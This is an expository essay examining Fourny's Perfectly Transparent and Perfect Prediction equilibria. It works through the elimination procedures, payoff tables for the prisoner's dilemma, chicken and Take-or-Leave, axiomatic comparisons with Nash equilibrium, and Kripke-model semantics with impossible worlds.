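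Binmore also has an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. One of Bob's two options is irrational, and because Bob is rational, he wouldn't choose it even if Alice did. If cooperating were the rational option, Bob would cooperate whatever Alice did. She could then get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, so cooperating wouldn't be rational for her. This is a serious problem for Hofstadter, who needs Bob to match Alice even when she makes the wrong choice.

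It is less of a problem for Fourny, whose argument doesn't require Bob to match Alice. If Alice had defected, Bob would have foreseen it. Cooperating would have given him 0, while defecting guarantees him at least 1, so he would have defected because he is rational. The disagreement is then about whether Bob would have foreseen her choice.

Binmore thinks perfect foresight of this kind is contradictory. In his analysis of Newcomb's problem, no game can meet three conditions at once: Alice moves after Bob, Bob knows what she will choose, and she has more than one choice. By the third condition, Binmore evidently means that Alice could choose either option after Bob's prediction, whatever it was. Fourny can accept all three conditions, because contingent free choice only requires that Alice choose differently in some other possible world, where Bob would also be right.

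Fourny also makes a more modest claim, which he takes from Dupuy, that players will reach the same outcome if they merely believe that they predict each other perfectly. This belief could explain why some people cooperate, but it doesn't protect them. If only Alice holds it, she cooperates, Bob defects, and she gets nothing. Fourny suggests that dissatisfied players could instead bargain on the basis of the theory, and sign a contract to act as though they predicted each other perfectly. Binmore could accept that, since a binding contract changes the game.

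### The elimination procedure

The PTE replaces Hofstadter's diagonal with a procedure that works on any table without ties, meaning that no player is indifferent between two outcomes:

1. For each of a player's strategies, find the worst payoff it could bring. The highest of these is the player's maximin payoff, which serves as their threshold.
2. Delete every outcome that gives any player less than their threshold.
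3. Work out new thresholds from the surviving outcomes, ignoring any strategy that has none left.
4. Repeat the deletions with the new thresholds until nothing more disappears.

If one outcome is left at the end, it is the PTE. In symbols, let S₀ be the set of all outcomes, S₁ the set that survives the first round, and so on. Player i's threshold in round k is

tᵢ(k) = max over i's strategies a of [ min of uᵢ(s) over outcomes s in Sₖ₋₁ where i plays a ]

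where uᵢ(s) is player i's payoff in outcome s, and the maximum covers only strategies that still have an outcome in Sₖ₋₁. The next set is

Sₖ = all outcomes s in Sₖ₋₁ with uᵢ(s) ≥ tᵢ(k) for every player i.

The prisoner's dilemma takes two rounds of elimination. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. At worst, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so both players' thresholds are 1. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so both thresholds rise to 2. This eliminates mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

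The first round is easy to justify. Suppose the row player is going to cooperate and knows the column player will defect. She will get 0, but would have got at least 1 by defecting, whatever the column player would then have done. She is therefore acting irrationally. Causal decision theorists can accept this argument too, because it doesn't depend on how the column player's choice would have varied with hers.

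The second round requires perfect prediction. Suppose that both players will defect and know it. Whether the row player is rational depends on what would have happened if she had cooperated. According to Fourny, she would still have been rational and would still have known the outcome. As shown in the first round, she wouldn't have knowingly cooperated with a defector, so the column player would have cooperated too. She would have got 2 instead of 1, so defecting is irrational.

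Ruling out defection doesn't automatically make cooperation rational, so Fourny checks this separately. Suppose both players are going to cooperate and know it. If the row player had defected, the column player would have foreseen it and defected too, to avoid getting 0. The row player would then have got 1 instead of 2, so she is right to cooperate. This argument relies on the column player's rationality in the alternative world, whereas the argument against defecting relied on the row player's. The argument for cooperating is also a little odd, because the alternative it considers is mutual defection, which the procedure has just ruled out. Fourny's formal model allows for this by including worlds that turn out to be impossible.

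### Rejecting a dominant strategy

The procedure can also select an outcome in an asymmetric game where one player has a dominant strategy and doesn't use it. Fourny's example comes from a search that Felipe Sulser ran on a dataset of games:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

F gives the row player more than D or E in every column. The column player's best response to F is C, so the only Nash equilibrium is (5, 6).

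The first step in finding the PTE is to identify the worst payoff for each strategy. For the row player these are 1 for D, 0 for E and 5 for F, so her threshold is the highest of these, 5. For the column player they are 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so his is 3. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) meet both thresholds.

In the second round, D guarantees the row player 6, because (6, 8) is the only outcome left in that row. F guarantees her only 5, so her threshold is 6. A now guarantees the column player 8, B guarantees 5 and C guarantees 6, so his threshold is 8. Only (6, 8) meets both thresholds, and it is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

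A Nashian row player would object that if the column player is choosing A, she can get 7 by switching to F. Fourny answers that the column player would have foreseen the switch. Staying with A would have given him 0, while C guarantees him at least 3, so he would have chosen B or C.

If he had chosen B, however, she would have got 8, more than the 6 she gets from D. The procedure counts F as worth only 5 because it uses the worst surviving outcome. That caution seems reasonable in this game, because a column player who foresaw F would prefer 6 from C to 5 from B. But the general test is weak. It treats a choice as irrational only if some other choice would certainly have been better, so a choice can pass without being the best one available.

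The example also shows why the procedure deletes single outcomes instead of whole rows and columns. Standard methods would first delete D and E as dominated strategies, which would remove (6, 8) before anyone had considered what the column player would do if the row player chose F. Fourny adds that each round must delete every outcome below the thresholds before the next round begins. Otherwise, an outcome that should have been deleted could raise a later threshold and wrongly eliminate others.

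### Uniqueness and Pareto-optimality

A game without ties has at most one PTE. To prove this, suppose that two or more outcomes survive a round. They differ in at least one player's strategy, so that player still has at least two strategies in play. Each of these strategies has a worst surviving payoff for the player, and these payoffs differ because there are no ties. The highest becomes the player's next threshold, so the next round deletes the outcomes that give the player the lower ones. Each round therefore deletes at least one outcome while two or more remain, and since the table is finite, the procedure ends with one outcome or none.

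The PTE is also Pareto-optimal. If another outcome gave every player more, it would have met every threshold in every round, because the PTE met them all. Both outcomes would then have survived, which is impossible because only one can.

These two results explain why the PTE agrees with superrationality in any symmetric game that has a PTE. If the PTE lay off the diagonal, swapping the players would turn it into a second PTE, which is impossible. It therefore lies on the diagonal, where all players get the same payoff. Any diagonal outcome with a higher payoff would be better for everybody, so the PTE must be the best outcome on the diagonal.

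Fourny's public goods game shows the procedure climbing the diagonal. Two players have $1 each and can put nothing, half or all of it into a pool, which grows by 50% and is then split equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 75 cents to the person who contributed it, so the Nash equilibrium is to contribute nothing. The procedure raises the thresholds from $1 to $1.25 and then $1.50, and leaves only the outcome in which both contribute everything. (Fourny's table gives $0.50 to someone who contributes half when the other contributes nothing. The correct figure is $0.875, but this doesn't change the result.)

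However, Pareto-optimality concerns only the players. Fourny also considers two firms that can each charge 2, 4 or 6. The cheaper firm makes the sale, and the firms split it if they charge the same price. In the PTE both charge 6, although either could win the whole sale by charging 4. Fourny says this maximises welfare, which is true for the firms but presumably not for their customers.

Nor does the PTE always make every player better off than the Nash equilibrium. Fourny notes that in some games one player gains and another loses. A small variation on his earlier example illustrates this:

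| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| F | 8, 1 | 5, 5 | 7, 6 |

F is again dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is (7, 6). The first thresholds are 5 and 3, which leave (6, 8), (5, 5) and (7, 6). The second are 6 and 8, which leave (6, 8) as the PTE. The row player therefore gets 6 instead of the 7 she would get at the Nash equilibrium. (7, 6) is also Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality is no reason for her to accept the loss.

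The row player also has a better complaint here than in the original game. If she had chosen F and the column player had foreseen it, his best response would have been C, and she would have got 7. The procedure still values F at 5 because (5, 5) survives the first round. Fourny can reply that (7, 6) isn't stable either. If the column player had chosen A, the row player would have foreseen it and avoided (8, 1), where the column player gets less than C guarantees him, so he would have got 8. But this argument is about his choice, and it doesn't show that she would have got less than 6 by choosing F. An agent who accepts that others would foresee her choice could therefore still reject the PTE in this game.

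Vanessa Kosoy also extended superrationality to arbitrary games in an informal forum post, proposing an equilibrium that transparent agents could reach while following CDT, provided they could modify themselves in restricted ways. Fernando Tohmé and Ignacio Viglizzo developed another extension in 2019, which describes superrational players by the beliefs they hold about one another. Fourny classifies their account as a version of EDT because it uses correlations between beliefs and actions instead of counterfactuals.

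### Chicken and other failures

Although most small games in Fourny's samples have a PTE, chicken does not. Two drivers race towards each other and can swerve or go straight:

| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Going straight could yield 0, while swerving yields at least 1, so both drivers' thresholds start at 1, which eliminates only the crash. In the remaining outcomes, a driver who goes straight always meets one who swerves, so going straight now guarantees 3. Both thresholds rise to 3, and since no outcome gives both drivers 3, none survives.

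Each driver reasons that the other would have foreseen her going straight and swerved to avoid a crash. Going straight is therefore the best choice for each, but they crash if both do it. Superrational drivers would both swerve, because (2, 2) is the best outcome on the diagonal. This is why the PTE matches superrationality only when a PTE exists.

Fourny says that his theory does give a result for chicken, which is that no outcome is stable under its assumptions. A theorist learns from this that two such players can't both be rational and perfectly predictable in this game, but it doesn't help a driver decide whether to swerve. The same problem arises in battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

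Ties cause a different failure. Suppose that two friends each choose sushi or pizza without consulting each other. They get 1 each if both choose sushi, 2 each if both choose pizza, and 0 each if they choose differently. Both options have a worst payoff of 0, so both thresholds are 0 and no outcome falls below them. The procedure stops at once with all four outcomes still in the table, even though both friends like the pizza outcome best. (Ties aren't always fatal. The pricing game has several, but the procedure still reaches a single outcome.)

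Fourny proposes breaking ties by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. This works for the two friends. The pizza outcome is still their favourite after such small changes, so it meets every threshold, and without ties the procedure must remove the other three outcomes. It works less well in what Binmore calls the Driving Game, where two drivers must choose the same side of the road and don't care which, because the result depends on the added amounts and the drivers need to know them. If the added amounts make the same side slightly better for both drivers, the PTE is for both to drive on that side. If they favour a different side for each driver, there is no PTE.

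The procedure uses only the ranking of payoffs, so the PTE of the prisoner's dilemma would still be mutual cooperation if the payoff for cooperating with a defector fell from 0 to −1,000,000. That makes sense if players predict each other perfectly, because a player who cooperates never meets a defector. But the size of that loss would matter a great deal to a player with even a small doubt about the predictions.

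Mixed strategies, which Fourny excludes, guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, but there is no corresponding theorem for the PTE. Hofstadter did consider random choices. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, if both players cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This increases up to p = 1, so superrational players cooperate with certainty. Now suppose that a lone defector gets 1,000, while the other payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed, so the PTE is still mutual cooperation, which pays each player 2. If both players tossed a coin instead, each would expect (2 + 0 + 1,000 + 1)/4, or about 251. The PTE is therefore Pareto-optimal only among outcomes that don't involve chance.

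In some games, players can win only by randomising. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided exactly one person does. If superrational players must all do the same thing, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does, and nobody wins. If each instead sends one with probability 1/20, there is about a 38% chance that someone wins, which gives each player a chance of just under 2%.

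### The axioms of Nash equilibrium

The examples so far show the PTE departing from Nash equilibrium in individual games. We can compare the two more systematically by taking a set of axioms that together single out Nash equilibrium and checking which ones the PTE violates. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) gives four such axioms. On any sufficiently rich class of games, a method of solving games satisfies all four if and only if it selects exactly the Nash equilibria. Like the PTE, the axioms require only that players can rank the outcomes.

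Crescenzi doesn't consider the PTE, but the prisoner's dilemma and the smaller games within it are enough to test it. It violates all four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | What happens to the PTE |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant strategies | A solution remains a solution if players lose strategies that it doesn't use | If the row player can't defect, the PTE changes from (2, 2) to (0, 3) |
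| Invariance to strictly dominated strategies | Removing strictly dominated strategies doesn't change the solutions | If the row player can't cooperate, the PTE changes from (2, 2) to (1, 1) |
| Joint optimality | If every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, playing those strategies is a solution | Defecting is best for both players in this sense, but (1, 1) isn't the PTE |
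| Merging consistency | An outcome that solves two smaller games also solves the game formed by merging them | (1, 1) is the PTE if either player is forced to defect, but not if both are free to choose |

Two of these violations, those of joint optimality and invariance to strictly dominated strategies, are unsurprising. Both conditions express the idea that dominance should determine what a player does, and anyone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma has already rejected that idea.

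Independence of irrelevant strategies looks more neutral. It adapts a familiar principle about individual choice. Someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still pick soup when the pie has run out. Under mutual cooperation the row player doesn't defect, so by analogy losing the option to defect shouldn't matter.

The PTE does change if the row player can only cooperate. The remaining outcomes are then (2, 2) and (0, 3). The column player can guarantee himself 3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives him only 2, is eliminated. The row player has no alternative to cooperating, so her threshold is only 0 and (0, 3) remains. In the full game she never defects, but her ability to do so rules out (0, 3), since she wouldn't knowingly accept 0, and she gets 2 instead.

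This isn't obviously a defect in the theory. The row player's options affect what the column player can expect from his own choices, whereas having pie on a menu doesn't affect the soup. Crescenzi's proof depends on treating the two cases alike. It shows that independence of irrelevant strategies and invariance to strictly dominated strategies together exclude every outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium. To exclude mutual cooperation, the proof reduces the game to one in which the column player can only cooperate. Defecting then gives the row player 3 instead of 2, so cooperating is dominated and mutual cooperation can't be a solution of the smaller game. By independence of irrelevant strategies, it can't be a solution of the full game either. But in the smaller game the column player can't respond to a defection that he foresaw, and NNDT relies on his ability to do so. A defender of NNDT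 can therefore reject independence of irrelevant strategies for the same reason that she rejects unilateral deviations.

The violation still has a practical drawback. Suppose that two players can at first only cooperate, and so get 2 each. If the column player gains the option to defect, the PTE becomes (0, 3). If the row player then gains it too, the PTE returns to (2, 2). Anyone looking for the PTE therefore has to know every option each player has, including those that nobody will use, and cannot first delete strictly dominated strategies as they safely could when looking for a Nash equilibrium.

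## Checking that the assumptions are consistent

Each round of elimination relies on claims about what the players would have known and done in circumstances that never arise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second round rules out mutual defection because a row player who had cooperated would still have been rational and known the outcome. It isn't obvious that players could meet such conditions in every possible world at once. Fourny examined this with a Kripke model, which is a set of possible worlds with relations that specify which worlds each player considers possible.

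### Rationality in one world and in all of them

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are rational, know that they all are, know that they all know it, and so on. The PTE requires that in every possible world the players are rational (*necessary rationality*) and know one another's strategies (*necessary knowledge of strategies*).

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny gives a short proof that necessary rationality implies common knowledge of rationality:

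1. Events are sets of worlds, so necessary rationality means that the event "everyone is rational" contains every possible world.
2. A player knows an event if it contains every world accessible to her. "Everyone is rational" contains all worlds, including those, so she knows it.
3. The same is true of every player in every world, so the event "everyone knows that everyone is rational" also contains every world. Applying step 2 to this event, and then to each new event in turn, gives common knowledge.

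Rationality can be common knowledge without being necessary, because common knowledge concerns only worlds that the players can't rule out, and a counterfactual can lead to a world that they have ruled out. Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect, know this, and treat each other's choice as fixed. Cooperating would have yielded 0 instead of 1, so each is rational, and their rationality is common knowledge. But in the counterfactual world where the row player knowingly cooperates with a defector, she is irrational, so rationality isn't necessary.

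The first round of elimination requires only rationality and knowledge of strategies in the actual world. Later rounds also require all players, including the one whose choice has changed, to be rational in worlds that don't come about. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines a weaker assumption, common counterfactual belief of rationality, which covers only the *other* players after a change of strategy. This weaker assumption therefore can't support the second-round argument against defecting.

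### Why one layer of worlds is not enough

The PTE's two assumptions, read literally, conflict with contingent free choice, which requires that a player take each of her options in some possible world. Fourny doesn't give the following argument, but it explains why his model needs several layers of worlds.

Suppose that a player chooses differently in different possible worlds of a finite game without ties. Take a possible world where her payoff is lowest. If she had chosen differently there, she would have been in another possible world with a different outcome. Her payoff would have been higher, since there are no ties and no possible world gives her less. She knows the outcome in both worlds, so her actual choice is irrational, which contradicts necessary rationality. Each player must therefore make the same choice in every possible world, which means that nobody could have chosen differently.

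In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, Fourny (2018) avoids this by limiting the players' logical abilities. A logically omniscient person knows everything that follows from what she knows, so she would know whether White can force a win in chess as soon as she learned the rules. Fourny's players know all the relevant facts in every world, an assumption he calls "outrageously unrealistic". But if one of them had chosen differently, they would all have been slightly worse at working out which outcomes are possible.

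### The parts of the model

The model has seven components:

| Component | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Ω | All the worlds, including impossible ones |
| Λ | The logically possible worlds |
| Ξ | The normal worlds, all of which are logically possible |
| σ | The strategies that the players choose in each world |
| Kᵢ | The worlds that fit what player i knows |
| Lᵢ | The worlds that player i considers logically possible |
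| f | The closest world in which a given player chooses a given strategy |

In a normal world, the players consider a world possible exactly when it is logically possible. In a non-normal world, a concept Kripke introduced in 1965, they consider every world possible and nothing necessary. Some non-normal worlds are logically possible, because ordinary logic still applies there and only the rules for "possible" and "necessary" differ.

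In a logically impossible world, the modeller chooses which statements are true, even if they contradict one another. Fourny takes this idea from a 1982 paper by Veikko Rantala. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2011) suggest that impossible worlds may be particularly suitable for representing an agent's own view of the world. For example, someone who hasn't finished a proof may regard an impossible outcome as possible.

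A player is then defined as rational if no change of strategy that she considers logically possible would have given her a higher payoff.

The reasoning would be circular if it didn't start from non-normal worlds, in which anything may happen. To find out which outcomes are possible, a player needs to know what she would have got by choosing differently, but this depends on which outcomes are possible. In a non-normal world, nobody has ruled out any outcomes yet, so she can rely only on the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, it shows that defecting guarantees her at least 1.

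Fourny arranges the worlds in levels. All worlds at level 0 are logically impossible, and those at level 1 are non-normal. Logically possible worlds from level 2 upwards are normal. The closest world in which a player changes strategy is one level lower. An outcome that the players rule out at one level stays ruled out at all higher levels.

### The prisoner's dilemma, level by level

To prove that such models exist, Fourny constructs one for any game without ties. Its closest-world function is pessimistic. When a player changes strategy, the others respond in the way that is worst for her, among the outcomes still possible one level lower. Applying this construction to the row player in the prisoner's dilemma gives the following results:

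| Outcome and level | If she had chosen differently | Her payoff would have been | Is she rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, level 1 | Both defect, level 0 | 1 instead of 2 | Yes |
| Both defect, level 1 | She alone cooperates, level 0 | 0 instead of 1 | Yes |
| She alone cooperates, level 1 | Both defect, level 0 | 1 instead of 0 | No |
| Both cooperate, level 2 | Both defect, level 1 | 1 instead of 2 | Yes |
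| Both defect, level 2 | Both cooperate, level 1 | 2 instead of 1 | No |
| Both cooperate, level 3 or higher | She alone defects, one level lower | 3 instead of 2, but in an impossible world | Yes |

The game is symmetric, so the column player's results are the same with the roles reversed. Fourny classifies a world as impossible if a player would be irrational there. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both possible at level 1, but only mutual cooperation is possible from level 2 upwards. These are the outcomes that survive the first and second rounds of elimination, respectively.

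Mutual defection is rational at level 1 because the row player assumes that the column player would have defected anyway. It is a Nash equilibrium for the same reason. At level 2 she knows that a rational player wouldn't knowingly cooperate with a defector, so she can no longer make that assumption.

Fourny proves that the levels match the rounds in every game without ties. An outcome is individually rational if and only if rational players who know one another's strategies can reach it in some logically possible world at level 1. For k ≥ 2, an outcome survives k rounds if and only if these players can reach it at level k with both assumptions true in all logically possible worlds. The PTE is the outcome they can reach at arbitrarily high levels.

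These theorems apply only to models with what Fourny calls full support, meaning that the model includes every outcome the assumptions allow at each level. Without this condition, a model could omit the worst outcome of a strategy, which would make the strategy look safer than it is and eliminate the wrong outcomes.

### What the pessimism does

The proof shows that some closest-world function makes the PTE rational, but not that players ought to use that function. This matters in the game from the previous section, where the PTE gives the row player 6 and the Nash equilibrium gives her 7. She plays D at the PTE, but would have got 7 by playing F if the column player had responded with C, his best reply.

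Fourny's construction assumes that the column player would have chosen B instead, which gives the row player only 5. He counts as rational in that level-1 world because he is pessimistic too. He assumes that if he had chosen C, she would have played D, leaving him with 3. A rational row player wouldn't knowingly have played D against C, because it would have given her only 2, while F guarantees her 5. He can make this assumption only because the players at level 1 haven't ruled anything out.

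The PTE is therefore consistent in this game, but the row player has to accept a prediction about the column player that depends on his expecting her to be irrational. If she instead supposed that he would choose his best reply to F, playing D would no longer be rational for her.

### The impossibility triangle

Fourny conjectures that no "useful" Kripke model can have players who are fully logically omniscient, are rational in every possible world, and know all the relevant facts in every world, including one another's strategies. He calls this an impossibility triangle. He doesn't prove it or define "useful". But if a useful model must let at least one player choose differently, the argument about the player's lowest payoff proves the conjecture for finite games without ties, because full logical omniscience would put all the possible worlds in a single layer, which that argument rules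 out.

If the conjecture is right, a theory of games has to drop one of the three assumptions. The Nash equilibrium account of mutual defection drops rationality in every world, since a player who switched to cooperating would be acting irrationally. Theories of translucent players drop complete knowledge of strategies. The PTE drops full logical omniscience, so it can't describe players who would have been perfect logicians whatever they had done. Even necessary rationality is limited in Fourny's model. In a normal world the players are necessarily rational, but this necessity is not itself necessary, because nothing is necessary in the non-normal worlds at level 1.

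Another drawback is that, from level 3 upwards, the row player's rationality no longer depends on comparing payoffs. At level 2, she cooperates because defecting would have given her 1 instead of 2. At the higher levels, she counts as rational only because she considers defecting logically impossible and, under Fourny's definition, anyone without a possible alternative is rational. The closest world in which she defects is the one Nash would have chosen, where the column player still cooperates and she gets 3, but she ignores it because it is impossible.

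In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny denies that eliminating strategies takes away a player's free will. She could still choose an eliminated strategy, but this would indicate that she wasn't rational or wasn't acting on the best of her knowledge, so the assumptions would be false. This is a reasonable account of an actual player who defects, but it fits poorly with necessary rationality, which was supposed to mean that she would have been rational even if she had chosen differently.

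### Reasoning from outcomes that turn out to be impossible

The same difficulty arises in a simpler form in the assurance game, where Peter can walk away or trust Mary. If Peter foresaw that Mary would cheat, he would walk away, so cheating can't be the outcome that both players foresee. But the theory then concludes that Peter trusts Mary and she cooperates, so the outcome used to eliminate cheating, Peter walking away, never happens either.

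Fourny and colleagues reply that this is an ordinary proof by contradiction. The assumption that Mary will cheat implies that Peter walks away, in which case she never gets the chance to cheat. The assumption is therefore false. It doesn't follow that Peter walks away, because a false statement can imply anything.

This answers the charge of outright contradiction, but it doesn't explain why Peter *would* have walked away. If a false statement implies any statement, the assumption that Mary will cheat also implies that Peter trusts her. The argument needs a true counterfactual about Peter, which elementary logic can't supply. The 2018 model offers a better answer for games in table form. In that model, an outcome that is impossible at one level can still be possible at a lower level, where the players evaluate a change of strategy. Mutual defection can therefore be the alternative to cooperation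 at level 2 although it is impossible there.

Richard Shiffrin and his colleagues avoid the problem in their theory of games with turns by eliminating outcomes only temporarily, so players may consider them again when they compare payoffs later. In Fourny's theory the elimination is permanent, as he explains in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*.

### Believing the assumptions

Nobody knows everyone else's strategies in every possible world, so in practice the theory relies on Dupuy's claim that players need only believe they predict one another perfectly.

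If both players in the prisoner's dilemma believe this, they cooperate, and each has predicted the other correctly. The result gives them no reason to doubt the belief, but it may still be false. If Alice had defected, Bob might have cooperated anyway, and she would have got 3, but they don't find this out because neither defects.

The belief is also fragile. Suppose Alice realises that Bob cooperates only because he believes in perfect prediction, and that he couldn't really have foreseen a defection. She then expects him to cooperate whatever she does, so she has a reason to defect. Each player must therefore think the belief is true, as well as know that they all hold it.

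In chicken, the belief can't be true, because no outcome survives the elimination.

Fourny's theorems don't directly cover agents with false beliefs, because his model describes knowledge, which has to be true. A model of belief would be closer to Bonanno's account of the cooperating player, in which the closest-world function represents what she thinks would happen.

If only one player holds the belief, the result depends on the game and on what the other player expects. The believer gets nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but the results vary in the asymmetric game from Sulser's dataset.

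| Who believes in perfect prediction | What they play | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | D and A | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | F and C | 5 | 6 |
| Only the row player, and the column player expects F | D and C | 4 | 4 |
| Only the row player, and the column player expects D | D and A | 6 | 8 |
| Only the column player | F and A | 7 | 0 |

When only the row player believes the theory behind the PTE and the column player doesn't know this, both do worse than at the Nash equilibrium. If the column player does know, he chooses A because it is his best reply to D, and they reach the PTE even though he rejects the theory. When only the column player believes the theory, the row player gains at his expense.

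Fourny and colleagues avoid these cases by limiting their theory to games in which all the players reason the same way and this is common knowledge. Their claim that belief is enough therefore applies to a group of believers, and it doesn't determine what a believer should do against someone she knows to be a conventional player.

Fourny nevertheless suggests that the belief could describe honest people. Someone who sincerely thinks that others can foresee her choices is less likely to betray them, whether or not she is right. But in the prisoner's dilemma, this belief isn't enough reason to cooperate. If Alice thinks that Bob can foresee her choice but will defect whatever he foresees, she expects to get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. To have a reason to cooperate, she must also believe that Bob would cooperate if he foresaw that she would.

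Fourny also describes a moral version, inspired by Dupuy's reading of Kant, in which a person has a duty to act as if others had anticipated her. Such a duty could give a lone believer a reason to cooperate even when she expects to lose by it, but the reason would no longer be that cooperating maximises her payoff.

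## Solving a game played in turns

The assumption that others would have foreseen a different choice is harder to accept when players take turns and see every move. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player knows what the other is doing, but in the assurance game, Mary already knows that Peter has trusted her when she decides whether to cheat him. Under the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE), she still reasons that he wouldn't have trusted her if she had been going to cheat.

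Fourny and colleagues define the PPE for finite trees in which the players observe all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They present it for two players, but the method extends to any number.

### Forward from the first move

Backward induction deals with the last decisions first. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents it as an algorithm. The algorithm finds a decision whose options all lead straight to outcomes, replaces that decision with the outcome that the player making it likes best, and repeats until no decisions are left. The result is unique if no player is ever indifferent between outcomes that could still follow their move. What the algorithm selects at a decision does not depend on how the players got there.

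The PPE procedure starts from the first decision and eliminates outcomes by two principles:

1. **Preemption.** At a decision that the game reaches, eliminate an outcome if the player there has another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for them. A player who foresaw the eliminated outcome would have taken that other branch and so prevented it.
2. **Rational choice.** If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player than every remaining outcome elsewhere, the player takes that branch, and the game reaches the next decision.

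One applies preemption until it eliminates no more outcomes, uses rational choice to move to the next decision, and repeats the process there. Eliminated outcomes stay eliminated, so a later player can't choose one even if they would prefer it.

In the assurance game, Peter can guarantee himself 0 by walking away. If he trusted Mary and she cheated, he would get −1, so preemption eliminates that outcome. The only remaining outcome of trusting her is that she cooperates and both get 1, so he trusts her. Backward induction on the same tree gives both players 0, because it starts with Mary's choice: she would cheat if trusted, so Peter walks away.

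### Parfit's hitchhiker

A puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. In *Functional Decision Theory*'s version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

| Outcome | Driver's ranking | Hitchhiker gets | In the assurance game |
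|---|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves her in the desert | Middle | −$1,000,000 | Peter walks away |
| Driver takes her and she pays | Best | −$1,000 | Mary cooperates |
| Driver takes her and she doesn't pay | Worst | $0 | Mary cheats |

The driver's rankings follow from the offer, since the driver wants to make the trip only if she pays. If the driver's prediction were perfect, then in the PPE the driver would take her and she would pay. Functional decision theory also recommends paying.

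Once she is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying can no longer help her. EDT recommends the same, because given that she has already arrived, learning that she was about to pay would only be bad news. NNDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but they differ here because EDT takes as given whatever the agent has observed. Under the PPE, supposing a different choice can change even what she has observed, so if she were going to keep the money, she would still be in the desert.

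### The Take-or-Leave game

In the Take-or-Leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time. Peter and Mary take turns either taking the whole pot, which ends the game, or leaving it, after which the referee adds a dollar. Fourny and colleagues remove ties by adjusting the payoffs so that the player who doesn't take the pot also gets more as it grows. The table shows the game with $5. Peter's payoffs follow Fourny and colleagues' worked example, and Mary's continue the same pattern.

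| Who takes the pot | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, at $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, at $2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter, at $3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary, at $4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter, at $5 | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, Mary would take $4 on the last turn, because leaving it would give her only $3. Peter would therefore take $3 on the turn before, and Mary would take $2 on the turn before that. So Peter takes $1 at the start and Mary gets nothing, although both would have done better by waiting.

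The PPE reasoning starts with Peter's choice at $1. He can guarantee himself 1 by taking it, so he would never let the game reach the outcome where Mary takes $2 and he gets 0, and that outcome is eliminated. The remaining outcomes after $1 give him 3, 2 or 5, all more than 1, so he leaves the dollar. Mary can't take the $2, so she leaves it too. At $3, Peter can guarantee himself 3, which eliminates the outcome where Mary takes $4 and he gets 2. Only the $5 outcome is left after that, so he leaves the $3, Mary leaves the $4, and he takes the $5. Peter gets 5 and Mary gets 3.

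Mary never has a real decision to make in this game, because Peter's foresight removes each of her chances to take the pot before she reaches it. The outcome also depends on the length of the game. If the referee had only $4, Peter would take $3 and leave Mary with $1, because letting her take $4 would give him only $2. So players who predict each other perfectly don't always wait until the end, although in both versions they play for longer than backward induction allows.

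### Newcombian states

In the games so far, one guarantee at each decision was enough. In larger trees, eliminating an outcome can raise the payoff another branch guarantees, which allows further eliminations. Fourny and colleagues give an example in which Peter can go left, where he might get −1 or 1, or right, where he might get 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

Going right guarantees Peter at least 0, which eliminates −1 on the left. Going left then guarantees him 1, which eliminates 0 on the right. Going right now guarantees him at least 2, which eliminates 1, the last outcome on the left. Peter therefore goes right, and the later players choose among the outcomes that give him 2, 3, 4 or 5.

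A "Newcombian state" is a record of such a chain of reasoning. It is a list of branches η = (η₁, η₂, …, ηₖ) in which no branch directly follows itself. The first entry is the branch under consideration, and the others explain why some of its outcomes are impossible. If T(η) is the set of outcomes that remain possible, then

T(η₁) = all remaining outcomes in branch η₁

T(η₁, …, ηₖ) = the outcomes in T(η₁) that are not worse for the player than the worst outcome in T(η₂, …, ηₖ)

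An empty set T(η₂, …, ηₖ) eliminates nothing. In the example, T(left, right) contains only the outcome worth 1, and T(right, left, right) contains every outcome on the right except the one worth 0. T(left, right, left, right) is empty, so Peter goes right.

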